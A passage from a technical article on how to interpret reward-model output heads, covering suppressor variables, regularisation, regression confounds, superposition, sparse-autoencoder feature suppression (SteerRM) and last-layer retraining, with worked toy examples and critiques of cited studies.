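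Measuring reliance on style also requires $\Delta x$, the change in the hidden state when only style changes. The score then changes by $w \cdot \Delta x$, which is $(1, -1) \cdot (1, 1) = 0$ in the first and third examples and $(1, 0) \cdot (0, 1) = 0$ in the second. The weights and covariances don't determine $\Delta x$, so finding it requires changing the style of a response and running the model again.

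### A reply to Haufe and colleagues

Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2025) criticise the pattern on similar grounds in *A lightweight generative model for interpretable subject-level prediction*. They argue that it can be highly misleading, because it comes out the same whichever parts of a brain scan a model uses, provided that the predictions are accurate. This happens because each entry is $\text{Cov}(x_i, r)/\text{Var}(r)$, which depends on the weights only through the scores. Suppose two coordinates both equal $c$. Heads with weights $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ all give the same scores and have the same pattern, $(1, 1)$, although the first head ignores the second coordinate.

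For a head fitted by ordinary least squares to a target $y$, the weights are $\text{Cov}(x)^{-1}\,\text{Cov}(x, y)$. Substituting this into the formula for the pattern gives $\text{Cov}(x, y)/\text{Var}(r)$. So, apart from its overall size, the pattern shows only how each input varies with the target, which can be calculated without fitting a model. Haufe and colleagues point this out. This is only roughly true for reward models because they use a different loss, but the pattern of an accurate reward model will mostly reflect the preference data.

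Mauri and colleagues distinguish between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works. A linear model's weights explain how the model works, while a pattern comes closer to explaining the world. Haufe and colleagues wanted to know where in the brain a process takes place, so the pattern suited their question. Reliance on content or style is a property of the model, so using the pattern instead of the weights would answer a different question.

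### Suppressors and attribution methods

Suppressors are also a problem for more elaborate methods. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022), in *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables*, built a dataset whose statistical relationships were all known and linear. They used it to test common methods for ranking a model's inputs by importance, including LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation. Most of the methods failed to distinguish important inputs from suppressors.

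The first toy head shows how this can happen. For a linear model, one common version of SHAP gives each input its weight times its distance from the average. That assigns $c + s$ to the first coordinate and $-s$ to the second. For a heavily formatted answer with $c = 1$ and $s = 3$, the attributions are 4 and −3, which suggests that formatting lowered the score by three points. The attributions add up to the correct score of 1, but any other split of the score would too. The contributions in the earlier sections are the same kind of quantity and have the same weakness.

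The result depends partly on what counts as important. Wilming and colleagues require an important input to have some statistical association with the target, so by their standard a method is wrong whenever it highlights a suppressor. But the head does use the suppressor, and without it the score would be $c + s$, which rewards style. A method that highlights $x_2$ therefore describes the calculation correctly, though it would be wrong to conclude that the head penalises style. The correlated style input in the second toy head also meets the association requirement, because it has a correlation of 0.6 with the target, even though it has no effect on the score. This doesn't contradict Wilming and colleagues, who propose the requirement only as a necessary condition, but it means that meeting the requirement is not evidence of reliance.

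### Different weights, same scores

Even a head's own weights are partly a matter of bookkeeping. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $x$ by $Mx$ and $w$ by $M^{-\top}w$ leaves every score unchanged:

$$(M^{-\top} w) \cdot (M x) = w^\top M^{-1} M x = w \cdot x$$

The simplest case is rescaling, which affects weights as a change of units does. A large entry in $w$ may only offset a small gain in the final normalisation step. Multiplying the gains into $w$ before interpreting it fixes this particular problem.

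Mixing coordinates is harder to deal with. If a head takes $c$ and $s$ as inputs with weights $(1, 0)$, rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees, to $(c + s)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(c - s)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the weights to $(0.71, 0.71)$. The output still doesn't depend on style, but the head now has two equal weights, each on a mixture of content and style.

The first and second toy heads are the same function in different coordinates. Both compute $c$ and have $s$ as their second coordinate, but the weight on $s$ is −1 in one and 0 in the other, only because their first coordinates differ. A feature's weight therefore depends on which other features are in the list. A pattern entry doesn't, since it involves only one input and the score.

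This affects sparse autoencoders too, because two trained on the same hidden states can learn different dictionaries. Suppose one has separate features for correctness and Markdown, while the other has a feature for "correct answer in Markdown" and another for Markdown alone. The second may need a negative weight on Markdown to produce the same scores as the first. The two sets of weights would seem to show different preferences even though they describe the same reward model.

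### How regularisation moves weight onto style

Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which helps a model generalise from limited data. Ridge regression adds $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ to the average squared error, and weight decay in neural networks is similar. The ridge weights satisfy

$$\big(\text{Cov}(x) + \lambda I\big)\, w = \text{Cov}(x, y)$$

Because the penalty squares each weight, two medium weights cost less than one large one. If content and style are correlated, ridge will therefore move some weight from content to style, even when the target is content alone. With coordinates $c$ and $s$ and target $c$, the weights on content and style are:

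| Correlation of $c$ and $s$ | No penalty | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 and 0 | 0.87 and 0.07 | 0.60 and 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 1 and 0 | 0.73 and 0.23 | 0.48 and 0.31 |

A head with weights of 0.48 and 0.31 does reward style, and a chatbot in training could exploit that. But it would be wrong to infer from the weights that the judges who supplied the preferences cared about style.

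Ridge does something stranger to the head with coordinates $c + s$ and $s$. With independent content and style and $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights are $(0.55, -0.36)$, and the score is

$$r = 0.55(c + s) - 0.36s = 0.55c + 0.18s \quad \text{(rounded)}$$

The weight on the style coordinate is still clearly negative, but the head now rewards style because the penalty shrank the suppressor's weight too far for it to cancel all the style in the first coordinate. So a negative weight on a stylistic feature, such as verbosity in HelpSteer2, doesn't show whether the head rewards or penalizes that feature overall.

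If two inputs are highly correlated, the data can hardly determine how to divide the weight between them. Suppose content $c$ and style $s$ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. Changing the weights from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$ changes the score by $0.5(s - c)$, which has a variance of $0.25 \times (2 - 1.98) = 0.005$, or half a percent of the variance of the original score. The two heads would give almost the same scores on data like the training set, but they could score a badly formatted correct answer very differently.

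Penalising the sum of the absolute weights (the lasso) makes many of them exactly zero. Haufe and colleagues warn that this doesn't make the weights easier to interpret, because a filter with few nonzero weights can extract a signal that is present in many inputs. In their simulation, the correlation between the weights and the true pattern rose from 0.44 to 0.65 with the lasso and 0.76 with ridge, still well below the 0.96 or more that the patterns achieved.

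### Regressing scores on features of the text

Another approach is to ignore the head, measure content and style in the text, and regress the scores on those measurements. With perfect measurements of $c$ and $s$, this would correctly give a coefficient of 1 for $c$ and 0 for $s$ for all three toy heads.

Style is much easier to measure than content. A program can count headings exactly, but it can only estimate whether an argument is sound. Suppose the score is exactly the true content quality, $c$, style has a correlation of 0.6 with it, and the available measure of content is $c$ plus random error with a variance of 1. Ordinary regression then gives a coefficient of 0.39 for content and 0.37 for style. Style's coefficient is nearly as large as content's, although style has no effect on the score, because style helps to predict the part of content that the noisy measure missed.

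Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026) ran into a similar problem with essays by American school students. In *Content vs. Form*, they ask how much of the gap in writing scores between richer and poorer students comes from what the students say and how much from the way they say it. They had about 20,800 essays that trained raters had scored from 1 to 6. They represented content by an embedding from the language model BERT, and style by 355 measures of syntax, vocabulary and cohesion. They then predicted the scores from each set separately and from both together. The table gives the share of variance explained, $R^2$:

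| Inputs | Poorer students | Richer students |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Style only | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.764 |

For the richer students, the content features alone explain 0.66 of the variance and the style features alone explain 0.75, but the two sets together explain only 0.764. The overlap is therefore $0.66 + 0.75 - 0.764 = 0.646$, which is 98% of what the content features explain. For the poorer students, the figure is about 97%. The overlap is also 86 to 87% of what the style features explain, so most of the explained variance could belong to either set, and these figures don't show that raters respond almost entirely to style.

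The measurements also favour style because an embedding is a crude measure of an argument. BERT processes only the first 512 tokens, so the embedding omits the end of many longer essays. The embedding also encodes some style, as Kunievsky and Pertusi acknowledge. Their prediction models were collections of decision trees and had no linear weights, but a linear model would still have had to divide the overlap between content and style among its weights somehow.

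They got very different results when they had GPT-4o rewrite each essay at six levels of writing quality while keeping its argument, then used their models to predict the scores. By this method, content accounts for 69% of the gap between richer and poorer students and style for 26%, with the rest due to differences in how the two groups' essays are scored. The 69% doesn't directly contradict the 98%, because the first describes a gap between groups and the second describes variance between essays. But anyone who had relied only on the regressions might have dismissed content as nearly irrelevant.

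### Cover letters and mirror-image coefficients

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) went further and interpreted individual coefficients. Eleven language models wrote 5,500 cover letters for real CVs, and nine models scored the letters from 1 to 10. For each evaluator, the researchers ran a ridge regression of the scores on 19 standardised features of the letter. Similarity to the job advertisement had the largest average coefficient, about 0.83, followed by readability at about 0.30.

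The regression has no separate term for how well the candidate suits the job, which could inflate both figures. Almost all the writers produced more readable letters for better-suited candidates, and the evaluators scored those candidates' letters 1.89 points higher on average. Some of the apparent effect of readability may therefore come from how well the candidate suits the job.

Pagan and colleagues also report that evaluators reward both readable text and long words, a combination that almost no writer achieves. But each coefficient describes a change in one feature while the others stay fixed, and readability usually falls as words get longer. Suppose the two features have a correlation of −0.8, with coefficients of 0.3 for readability and 0.2 for word length (the correlation and the 0.2 are invented). Lengthening the words by one standard deviation would usually lower readability by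 0.8 standard deviations, so the score would change by $0.2 - 0.8 \times 0.3 = -0.04$. Word length can therefore have a positive coefficient even if using longer words makes no difference to the score in practice, or slightly lowers it.

Pagan and colleagues' boldest interpretation concerns emotional tone. A classifier gave each letter a probability for each of seven emotions, including joy and neutral. The seven probabilities add up to 1, so letters with more joy tend to have less neutral. The evaluators' coefficients on joy and neutral were also nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. Pagan and colleagues argue that the regression didn't have to produce this pattern, because it fits the two coefficients independently, and they call the pattern "a genuine preference structure".

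The regression doesn't fit them independently, however, and ridge largely forces the mirror image. Let $p_j$ be the probability of emotion $j$, $\bar p_j$ its average and $\sigma_j$ its standard deviation. The standardised feature is $z_j = (p_j - \bar p_j)/\sigma_j$, and since both the probabilities and their averages add up to 1,

$$\sum_j \sigma_j z_j = \sum_j p_j - \sum_j \bar p_j = 0$$

Adding $k\sigma_j$ to every emotion's coefficient $\beta_j$ therefore doesn't change any prediction, whatever the value of $k$. Ridge chooses the version with the smallest sum of squares, and setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives

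$$\sum_j \sigma_j \beta_j = 0$$

Joy and neutral make up about 94% of the total probability on average, so the other five emotions probably vary much less and contribute little to this sum. That leaves $\sigma_{\text{joy}}\,\beta_{\text{joy}} \approx -\sigma_{\text{neutral}}\,\beta_{\text{neutral}}$. The two coefficients must then have opposite signs, and the nine evaluators will fall close to a straight line whatever their preferences. Pagan and colleagues also note that the trade-off is slightly steeper among evaluators than among writers, but the slope depends mainly on the two standard deviations, so it isn't evidence of a preference either.

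In a simplified case with only joy and neutral, the two standardised features are exact opposites. Suppose an evaluator's score rises by 0.4 for each standard deviation of joy. Coefficients of $(0.4, 0)$, $(0, -0.4)$ and $(0.2, -0.2)$ on joy and neutral then make identical predictions. The first looks like a reward for joy, the second like a penalty for neutrality, and the third like both. Ridge regression with a light penalty gives the third, because its squared coefficients add up to 0.08 instead of 0.16.

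The evaluators may still prefer joyful letters. The constraint would also allow coefficients of zero or with the signs reversed, yet all nine evaluators have a negative coefficient on neutral. This is some evidence that joyful letters score higher than neutral ones with similar values on the other features. The equal and opposite coefficient on joy reflects the same preference, so it adds no further evidence. Dropping neutral from the regression would make this clear, since the coefficient on joy would then describe the effect of replacing neutral with joy. Testing whether tone itself is responsible would require rewriting the same letters in both tones and scoring them again.

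## When content and style share directions in the hidden state

The toy heads above had two coordinates for two properties, but a language model probably has to represent far more properties of a text than its hidden state has coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that networks do this by giving each property, or feature, its own direction and letting the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, so the direction of any further feature has to overlap with some of the others.

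### What overlap does to a weight

Suppose feature $j$ has the value $f_j$ and a direction $u_j$ of length 1, and the hidden state is the sum of $f_j u_j$ over all features. In a survey of the subject, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split a linear readout of feature $i$ along a vector $v$ into two parts (leaving out noise):

$$v \cdot h = (v \cdot u_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (v \cdot u_j)\, f_j$$

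The first term is the signal. The second is cross-talk, which comes from every other feature whose direction isn't at right angles to $v$.

The number of features alone forces only a little overlap. If a network spreads 131,072 features as evenly as possible over 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two feature directions is typically about ±0.015. If 50 other features are active with a strength of 1 and random signs, the cross-talk is around $\sqrt{50} \times 0.015 \approx 0.11$, compared with a signal of 1.

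A crowded two-dimensional example makes the effect easier to see. Put correctness, Markdown and politeness at 120 degrees to each other:

$$u_C = (1, 0), \qquad u_M = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad u_P = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A head with $w = (1, 0)$ points in the direction of correctness, but its weights on the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Adding Markdown lowers the score by 0.5, so the weight correctly measures the head's reliance on Markdown. But the penalty comes from the direction in which the network stores Markdown, so it doesn't show that the judges disliked it. No head could reward correctness alone, because the three directions add up to zero and so the three weights must too.

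Contributions mislead in a different way. A correct plain-text response has the hidden state $(1, 0)$, whose dot product with the Markdown direction is −0.5. Multiplying this by Markdown's weight, also −0.5, gives Markdown a contribution of +0.25, although the response contains no Markdown. Removing the Markdown direction from this hidden state would lower the score from 1 to 0.75, which takes away a quarter of the reward for being correct.

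A nonlinear decoder can remove some of this cross-talk. In the three-feature example, a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers the features exactly when only one is active, because all the cross-talk is negative. Shi, Li and colleagues also describe a case where two rarely active features share one dimension. A ReLU decoder recovers almost all of their variance, while no linear decoder recovers more than half. An output head is linear, so it can't filter out cross-talk itself, but the layers below it can, and they only need to provide one clean direction for the score. A reward model can therefore score responses well even if nobody can split its final hidden state cleanly into content and style.

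### Features that occur together

Overlap can be much larger when features are correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. When the compression was strong, the autoencoders gave related words similar directions, which helped them rebuild the input. For example, the presence of "December" also raised the output for "Christmas", which was often correct because the two words tend to appear in the same passages.

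The clusters weakened when the researchers increased the number of dimensions from 200 to 800, but reappeared when they added weight decay. Weight decay penalizes squared weights, which favors solutions where features share directions. In a network with $d$ features and $m$ dimensions, keeping every feature at full strength and filtering out the cross-talk needs squared weights that add up to about $d$, while the best shared solution needs only $m$.

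Suppose that worked steps ($f_1$) and Markdown ($f_2$) always appear together in the training data. A network can store both in one dimension as $h = (f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and estimate either one as $h/\sqrt{2} = (f_1 + f_2)/2$. This estimate is 1 when both are present and 0 when both are absent, so it is always right in training. But it is 0.5 for a Markdown answer without steps and for a plain answer with steps. A head that is meant to add one point for steps therefore adds half a point for Markdown alone, and no choice of $w$ can prevent this because $h$ has the same value in both cases. In this case, sharing a dimension makes the head actually rely on style. Prieto and colleagues studied words in autoencoders, so it is only a guess that reward models store correctness and formatting this way.

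### SteerRM

Sun and colleagues tried to separate format from content inside trained reward models. Their method, SteerRM, suppresses a few SAE features while the model scores a response, without retraining it.

They used 500 pairs of responses that differed only in Markdown, a quarter each from code, maths, reasoning and chat. To turn hidden states into features, they used Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on the base Llama 3.1 8B model, with 131,072 features per layer. They averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of a response, then subtracted the plain-text average from the Markdown average. A good format feature should show a large difference (strength) that varies little between pairs (stability), so they scored feature $j$ by

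$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar\mu_j$ is the mean difference and $\bar\sigma_j$ its spread, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Two features with a strength of 0.6 and spreads of 0.2 and 0.5 would score about 3.0 and 1.2. They kept the ten features with the highest scores across layers 0 to 9. When scoring a response, they set those features to zero and passed the SAE's reconstruction on to the next layer.

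They compared this with a simpler method, which subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain-text hidden states at each layer. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench's three splits, in per cent, for the six reward models whose baselines appeared earlier:

| Reward model | SteerRM: Easy | Normal | Hard | Subtraction: Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 |
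| QRM | 81.1 | 71.2 | 54.9 | 46.8 | 46.4 | 49.6 |
| URM | 78.3 | 73.0 | 61.0 | 20.3 | 54.2 | 80.9 |
| Base-RM | 81.3 | 71.8 | 54.4 | 43.1 | 48.7 | 55.7 |
| Instruct-RM | 87.1 | 75.1 | 50.1 | 65.1 | 60.9 | 52.6 |
| Tulu | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 | 53.9 | 48.6 | 44.4 |

On average, SteerRM raises Hard accuracy by 7.3 points but lowers Easy accuracy by 5.1 and Normal accuracy by 1.0. Some loss on Easy is desirable, because a preference for richer style inflates the baseline accuracy there. The average gap between Easy and Hard shrinks by about 30%, from 41.9 points to 29.5. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from length and detail, which RM-Bench also varies.

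The choice of features is less stable than it appears from average accuracy. When the researchers identified features for Skywork's model from 100 pairs instead of 500, six of the top ten stayed the same, but the gain on Hard fell from 9.2 points to 1.4. With 1,000 pairs, the gain was 6.8 points. They describe performance with 100 pairs as comparable to the default, which is fair for average accuracy (70.6 against 71.5) but not for format bias.

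Replacing the hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions also discards whatever the SAE did not reconstruct. In layers 0 to 9, this error alone changes the score by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. A run that uses the reconstructions without suppressing any features would show how much of the result comes from this error.

SteerRM gave similar results on a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2, where Hard accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8% and Normal accuracy barely changed. SteerRM also tested politeness by adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 pairs. This lowered the accuracy of Skywork's model from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. That recovery amounts to ten pairs, so it is encouraging but not precise.

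### Entanglement or a crude edit

Subtracting the average difference lowered average accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to guessing. Sun and colleagues argue that content and format are entangled in the average difference, so subtracting it removes both.

That may be part of the explanation, but the edit is also very crude. It subtracts the same vector $d$ from every response, whether or not the response contains Markdown, and this leaves the difference between two hidden states unchanged:

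$$(h_1 - d) - (h_2 - d) = h_1 - h_2$$

If the subtraction were done at the head's input, it couldn't change any preference, however much content $d$ contained. It can change preferences only because the later layers are nonlinear and respond differently to the shifted states. The collapse therefore shows that those layers work badly on such states, and a large enough vector unrelated to Markdown might have the same effect.

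The subtraction is probably too large as well. The residual stream carries changes forward, so a vector subtracted at one layer is still missing at the next, where the method subtracts the full difference again. Suppose Markdown shifts the hidden state by the same $d$ at ten layers, and nothing else reacts to the edits. Subtracting at all ten would remove a total of $10d$ from every response, although a Markdown response contained only $d$ and a plain response contained none. Zeroing an SAE feature instead removes only as much of the feature as is present.

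The results for Skywork's model look more like overcorrection than a loss of content alone. A scorer that always chose the plainer response would get 0% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 100% on Hard. After the subtraction, the model gets 20.8%, 54.0% and 81.5%, so its preference for rich style has reversed. URM's results are almost the same, but they add little independent evidence because URM is a fine-tuned version of Skywork's model. The subtraction also reduced the Skywork model's accuracy on safety prompts from 96.5% to 50.1%, which suggests general damage. SteerRM barely affected that accuracy.

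Two controls would help. The first subtracts a random vector of the same length at the same layers. The second removes only the component along the Markdown direction, once, at a single layer. If Normal accuracy stayed high under the first control but dropped under the second, entanglement would be the better explanation.

The SAE features are more direct evidence of entanglement. Sun and colleagues display a format feature that activates on headings and code blocks, mostly in software installation instructions, and they acknowledge that it mixes formatting with coding content. This kind of problem is hard to see from the automatic labels. GPT-4o-mini described a feature for bold-type markers as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", which someone could easily count as content.

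### Early features and a late head

Most of the 100 features with the highest format scores are in layers 1 to 3. The search covered only layers 0 to 9, so later layers may have format features too. The researchers stopped there because the SAEs reconstruct the reward model's hidden states poorly after layer 9. The error grows by orders of magnitude, and scores calculated from the reconstructions become erratic.

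Sun and colleagues think reward training caused this by changing the later layers. However, they report in their appendix that the SAEs' errors on the reward model closely match those on the base model, which had no reward training. The SAEs may just be worse at later layers, but either way they aren't reliable near the head.

This seriously limits what $w$ can show about style. The head of an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model uses the output of layer 31, at the final token only. A layer 2 feature for bold type is active at the asterisks, usually many tokens earlier, and can affect the score only if attention carries its information to the final token. The feature therefore has no direct path to the score for $w \cdot d_i$ to measure. An SAE trained on the head's input would avoid this problem, but Sun and colleagues suggest that the model has increasingly combined format with meaning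 by that layer.

Their transfer experiment shows how much the later layers matter. They took the ten features chosen for Skywork's model and suppressed the same ten in the other five. For four of these, Hard accuracy rose by 1.3 to 14.2 points, Easy fell by 11 to 15 and Normal fell by at most 3.4. Tulu's model reacted far more strongly:

| Features suppressed in Tulu's model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
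|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 |
| Ten chosen for Tulu | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 |
| Ten chosen for Skywork | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 |

All six models descend from Llama 3.1 8B, so their early layers represent Markdown in similar ways, but their later layers use that information differently because of reward training. Tulu's model started with the widest gap between Easy and Hard, which suggests that it relied most on style. Its 10.4-point drop on Normal shows that it lost more than a style preference, perhaps because it is one of the models that use formatting features partly to judge clarity.

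The strength-stability score, like the one in SAFER, ignores how much a feature affects the reward, so the ten features chosen for Tulu may not be the ten that affect its reward most. This could explain why another model's features had a larger effect than Tulu's own.

### When SAEs mix correlated properties

SteerRM works only as well as the SAE separates format from everything else. SAEs have difficulty separating correlated properties, even when the network stores them in perfectly separate directions.

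One problem arises when a property occurs only with a broader one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy model with four features in orthogonal directions and an SAE with enough units for all four. The SAE recovered the features perfectly when they occurred independently. When the researchers allowed feature 1 to occur only with feature 0, the SAE's unit for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and its unit for feature 1 contained both directions. This kind of absorption reduces the number of active units, because one unit represents both features.

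They found the same thing in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. One unit seemed to detect words that start with S, but it failed on the word "short". A unit for "short" activated instead, and it contained some of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine with that direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the main unit's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and more often in the wider and sparser ones. As *SAEBench* (2025) notes, the affected unit might work on 95% of the words that start with S and fail on an arbitrary 5%. A few examples of a unit activating would probably not reveal this.

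In a reward model, absorption could easily cause style to be counted as content. Suppose Python code always appears in a Markdown code block, and the head gives 0.3 for Markdown and 0.1 for Python. After absorption, the Python unit contains both directions and contributes 0.4. Someone who labels it "Python code" would count all 0.4 as content, although three quarters of it is for Markdown. Suppressing the Markdown unit would have no effect on responses with Python code, because it is already off for them.

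The opposite problem occurs when an SAE has too few units. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that such an SAE mixes part of a missing feature into the units of features correlated with it. In one of their toy models, the SAE has a single unit for two features at right angles. Call them "worked solution" and "boxed answer". A worked solution appears alone with probability 0.3 and with a boxed answer with probability 0.1, and a boxed answer never appears alone. If the unit represents only the worked solution, the average squared error is 0.10, because it misses every box. The best unit points along

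$$u_{\text{solution}} + 0.30\, u_{\text{box}}$$

which lowers the error to 0.07. Now suppose a head gives 1 point for the box and nothing for the solution. After rescaling the unit to length 1, its weight is 0.29. It looks as though the head rewards worked solutions, when all of that weight comes from the box.

In a toy model with correlated features that could each occur alone, either a strong enough sparsity penalty or a unit for each feature prevented the SAE from mixing them. Real SAEs probably have fewer units than the network has features. The researchers looked for mixing in SAEs with 128 to 65,536 units by adding 64 units to each and measuring how far the old units moved away from the new ones. The effect shrank with width but never reached zero. Absorption gets worse with width, so changing the width reduces one problem but worsens the other.

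An SAE can reconstruct its input well and still have either problem. Shi, Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions and SAEs with 3,200 units. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance, but in one setting only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match among the SAE's units. The features were independent, so correlation between them can't explain the poor match.

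### "Good reasoning" and finished solutions

Correlated properties can also mislead researchers when they choose which features to interpret. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features of good reasoning. They selected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions that a language model had written during reinforcement learning. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states for these solutions.

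They measured separation by the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and 1 when they are perfectly distinct. With all the features, the score was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 when they kept only the features that individually separated the groups and mapped these into a low-dimensional plot. But selecting features because they separate two groups tends to produce separated groups. A public SAE not trained on these solutions had no features that passed the selection test, and its 50 best features gave a silhouette score of only 0.02.

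The two groups also differed in format and length. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed final answer and all closed their reasoning section properly, compared with 69% and 83% of the others. Their median length was 1,211 words, compared with 453 for the others. A classifier that used only these three properties reached an AUC of 0.70. One that used the words of the text and no hidden states reached 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out data. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete.

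When they removed digits and answer-formatting cues from the text as a control, the word-based classifier still reached 0.83, so the groups must also differ in other ways that could confound the result, perhaps in topic or vocabulary. The AUC of 0.70 is also imprecise, with a reported spread of 0.20. Completeness is partly content, because a solution that stops halfway leaves out its conclusion, while the box around an answer is purely style. A better way to look for features of reasoning would be to compare finished correct solutions with finished wrong ones of similar length on the same problems.

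## Editing or retraining the head

If a model's reliance on style comes from its output head, changing the head alone should remove it. Researchers can test this by editing only the head and checking whether the model ranks responses better. Zhang and colleagues ran a small version of this test by scaling one weight in SARM's head. SteerRM is a different kind of test because it suppresses features in early layers. The best evidence that changing the head can work comes from image classification.

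### Last-layer retraining in image classifiers

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied classifiers that had learned shortcuts. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images. A network trained on these images can do well by relying on the background, but it then does badly on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

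The researchers kept the trained network, threw away its last layer, and fitted a new one by logistic regression on a small dataset in which every combination of class and shortcut was equally common. They repeated this with ten balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The table gives accuracy for the worst combination and on average, in per cent:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Worst, before | Worst, after | Average, before | Average, after |
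|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Average performance should drop somewhat, because the averages weight each combination by how common it was in training, and the shortcut works for most training examples. The worst-case results are about as good as with Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network and requires a label for the combination in every training example.

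The hidden state must therefore have already contained good information about the birds. Another experiment confirms this: a network trained only on matching backgrounds got 38.4% on the worst combination, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the weights the last layer gives to the features, not in the features themselves. That is a fair account of where to fix the problem, but it doesn't mean that the old head had a large weight on the shortcut. In the earlier toy hidden state with coordinates $c + s$ and $s$, a head with weights $(1, 0)$ outputs $c + s$, so it relies on style even though it gives no weight to the pure style coordinate. Retraining on balanced data would give the suppressor weights $(1, -1)$, which cancel style, but someone comparing the two heads might easily conclude that only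 the new one uses it.

### When retraining the head fails

A new head can't use information that the layers below have lost. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues placed an easy digit above a harder image, and the digit always predicted the label in training. The network then had 0% accuracy on images where the two halves disagreed. A new head could still identify the lower half when it was a digit or a piece of clothing, but did much worse on cars and trucks. When 1% of the training images broke the pattern, the new head did nearly as well on cars and trucks as a network trained without the shortcut.

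Texture is a more realistic case. When an object's shape and texture point to different classes, a standard ImageNet classifier goes by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining the head on images without their normal texture raised this to 34.0%, about a fifth of the gain from training a whole network on such images, which gave 81.4%. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. It reports that training a new classifier on features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

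Features can also mix the shortcut with the content. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign lesions but none of the malignant ones had a coloured patch next to them, so the researchers pasted patches into some malignant images to make a balanced set.

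| Images | Accuracy, old head | Accuracy, new head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Using activation maps, Le and colleagues found neurons that respond to the lesion in images without a patch but switch to the patch in images that have one. The new head still uses some of these neurons. A single weight on such a neuron can't keep its response to the lesion and drop its response to the patch.

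The accuracies also suggest that the new head may have learned a new shortcut, treating pasted patches as a sign of cancer. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility. With the old head, pasted patches made no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions, so the network may not have treated pasted patches like real ones. With the new head, they raise that accuracy by 13 points.

A retrained head learns whatever correlations are in its data, just as the original did, so retraining doesn't by itself make it prefer content. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why some earlier work found gains even with unbalanced data. They varied the balance of both the original training set and the retraining set, from one minority example for every 20 majority examples to equal numbers. Retraining gave significant gains only when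 the retraining set was more balanced than the original training set. The earlier methods had improved the balance indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples that the original network got wrong.

Retraining only the last layer also leaves the shortcut in the hidden state, because the layers below are frozen. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) notes that this retraining changes how much each feature contributes to the output, but not how easily a linear classifier can detect the shortcut.

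### HARVE

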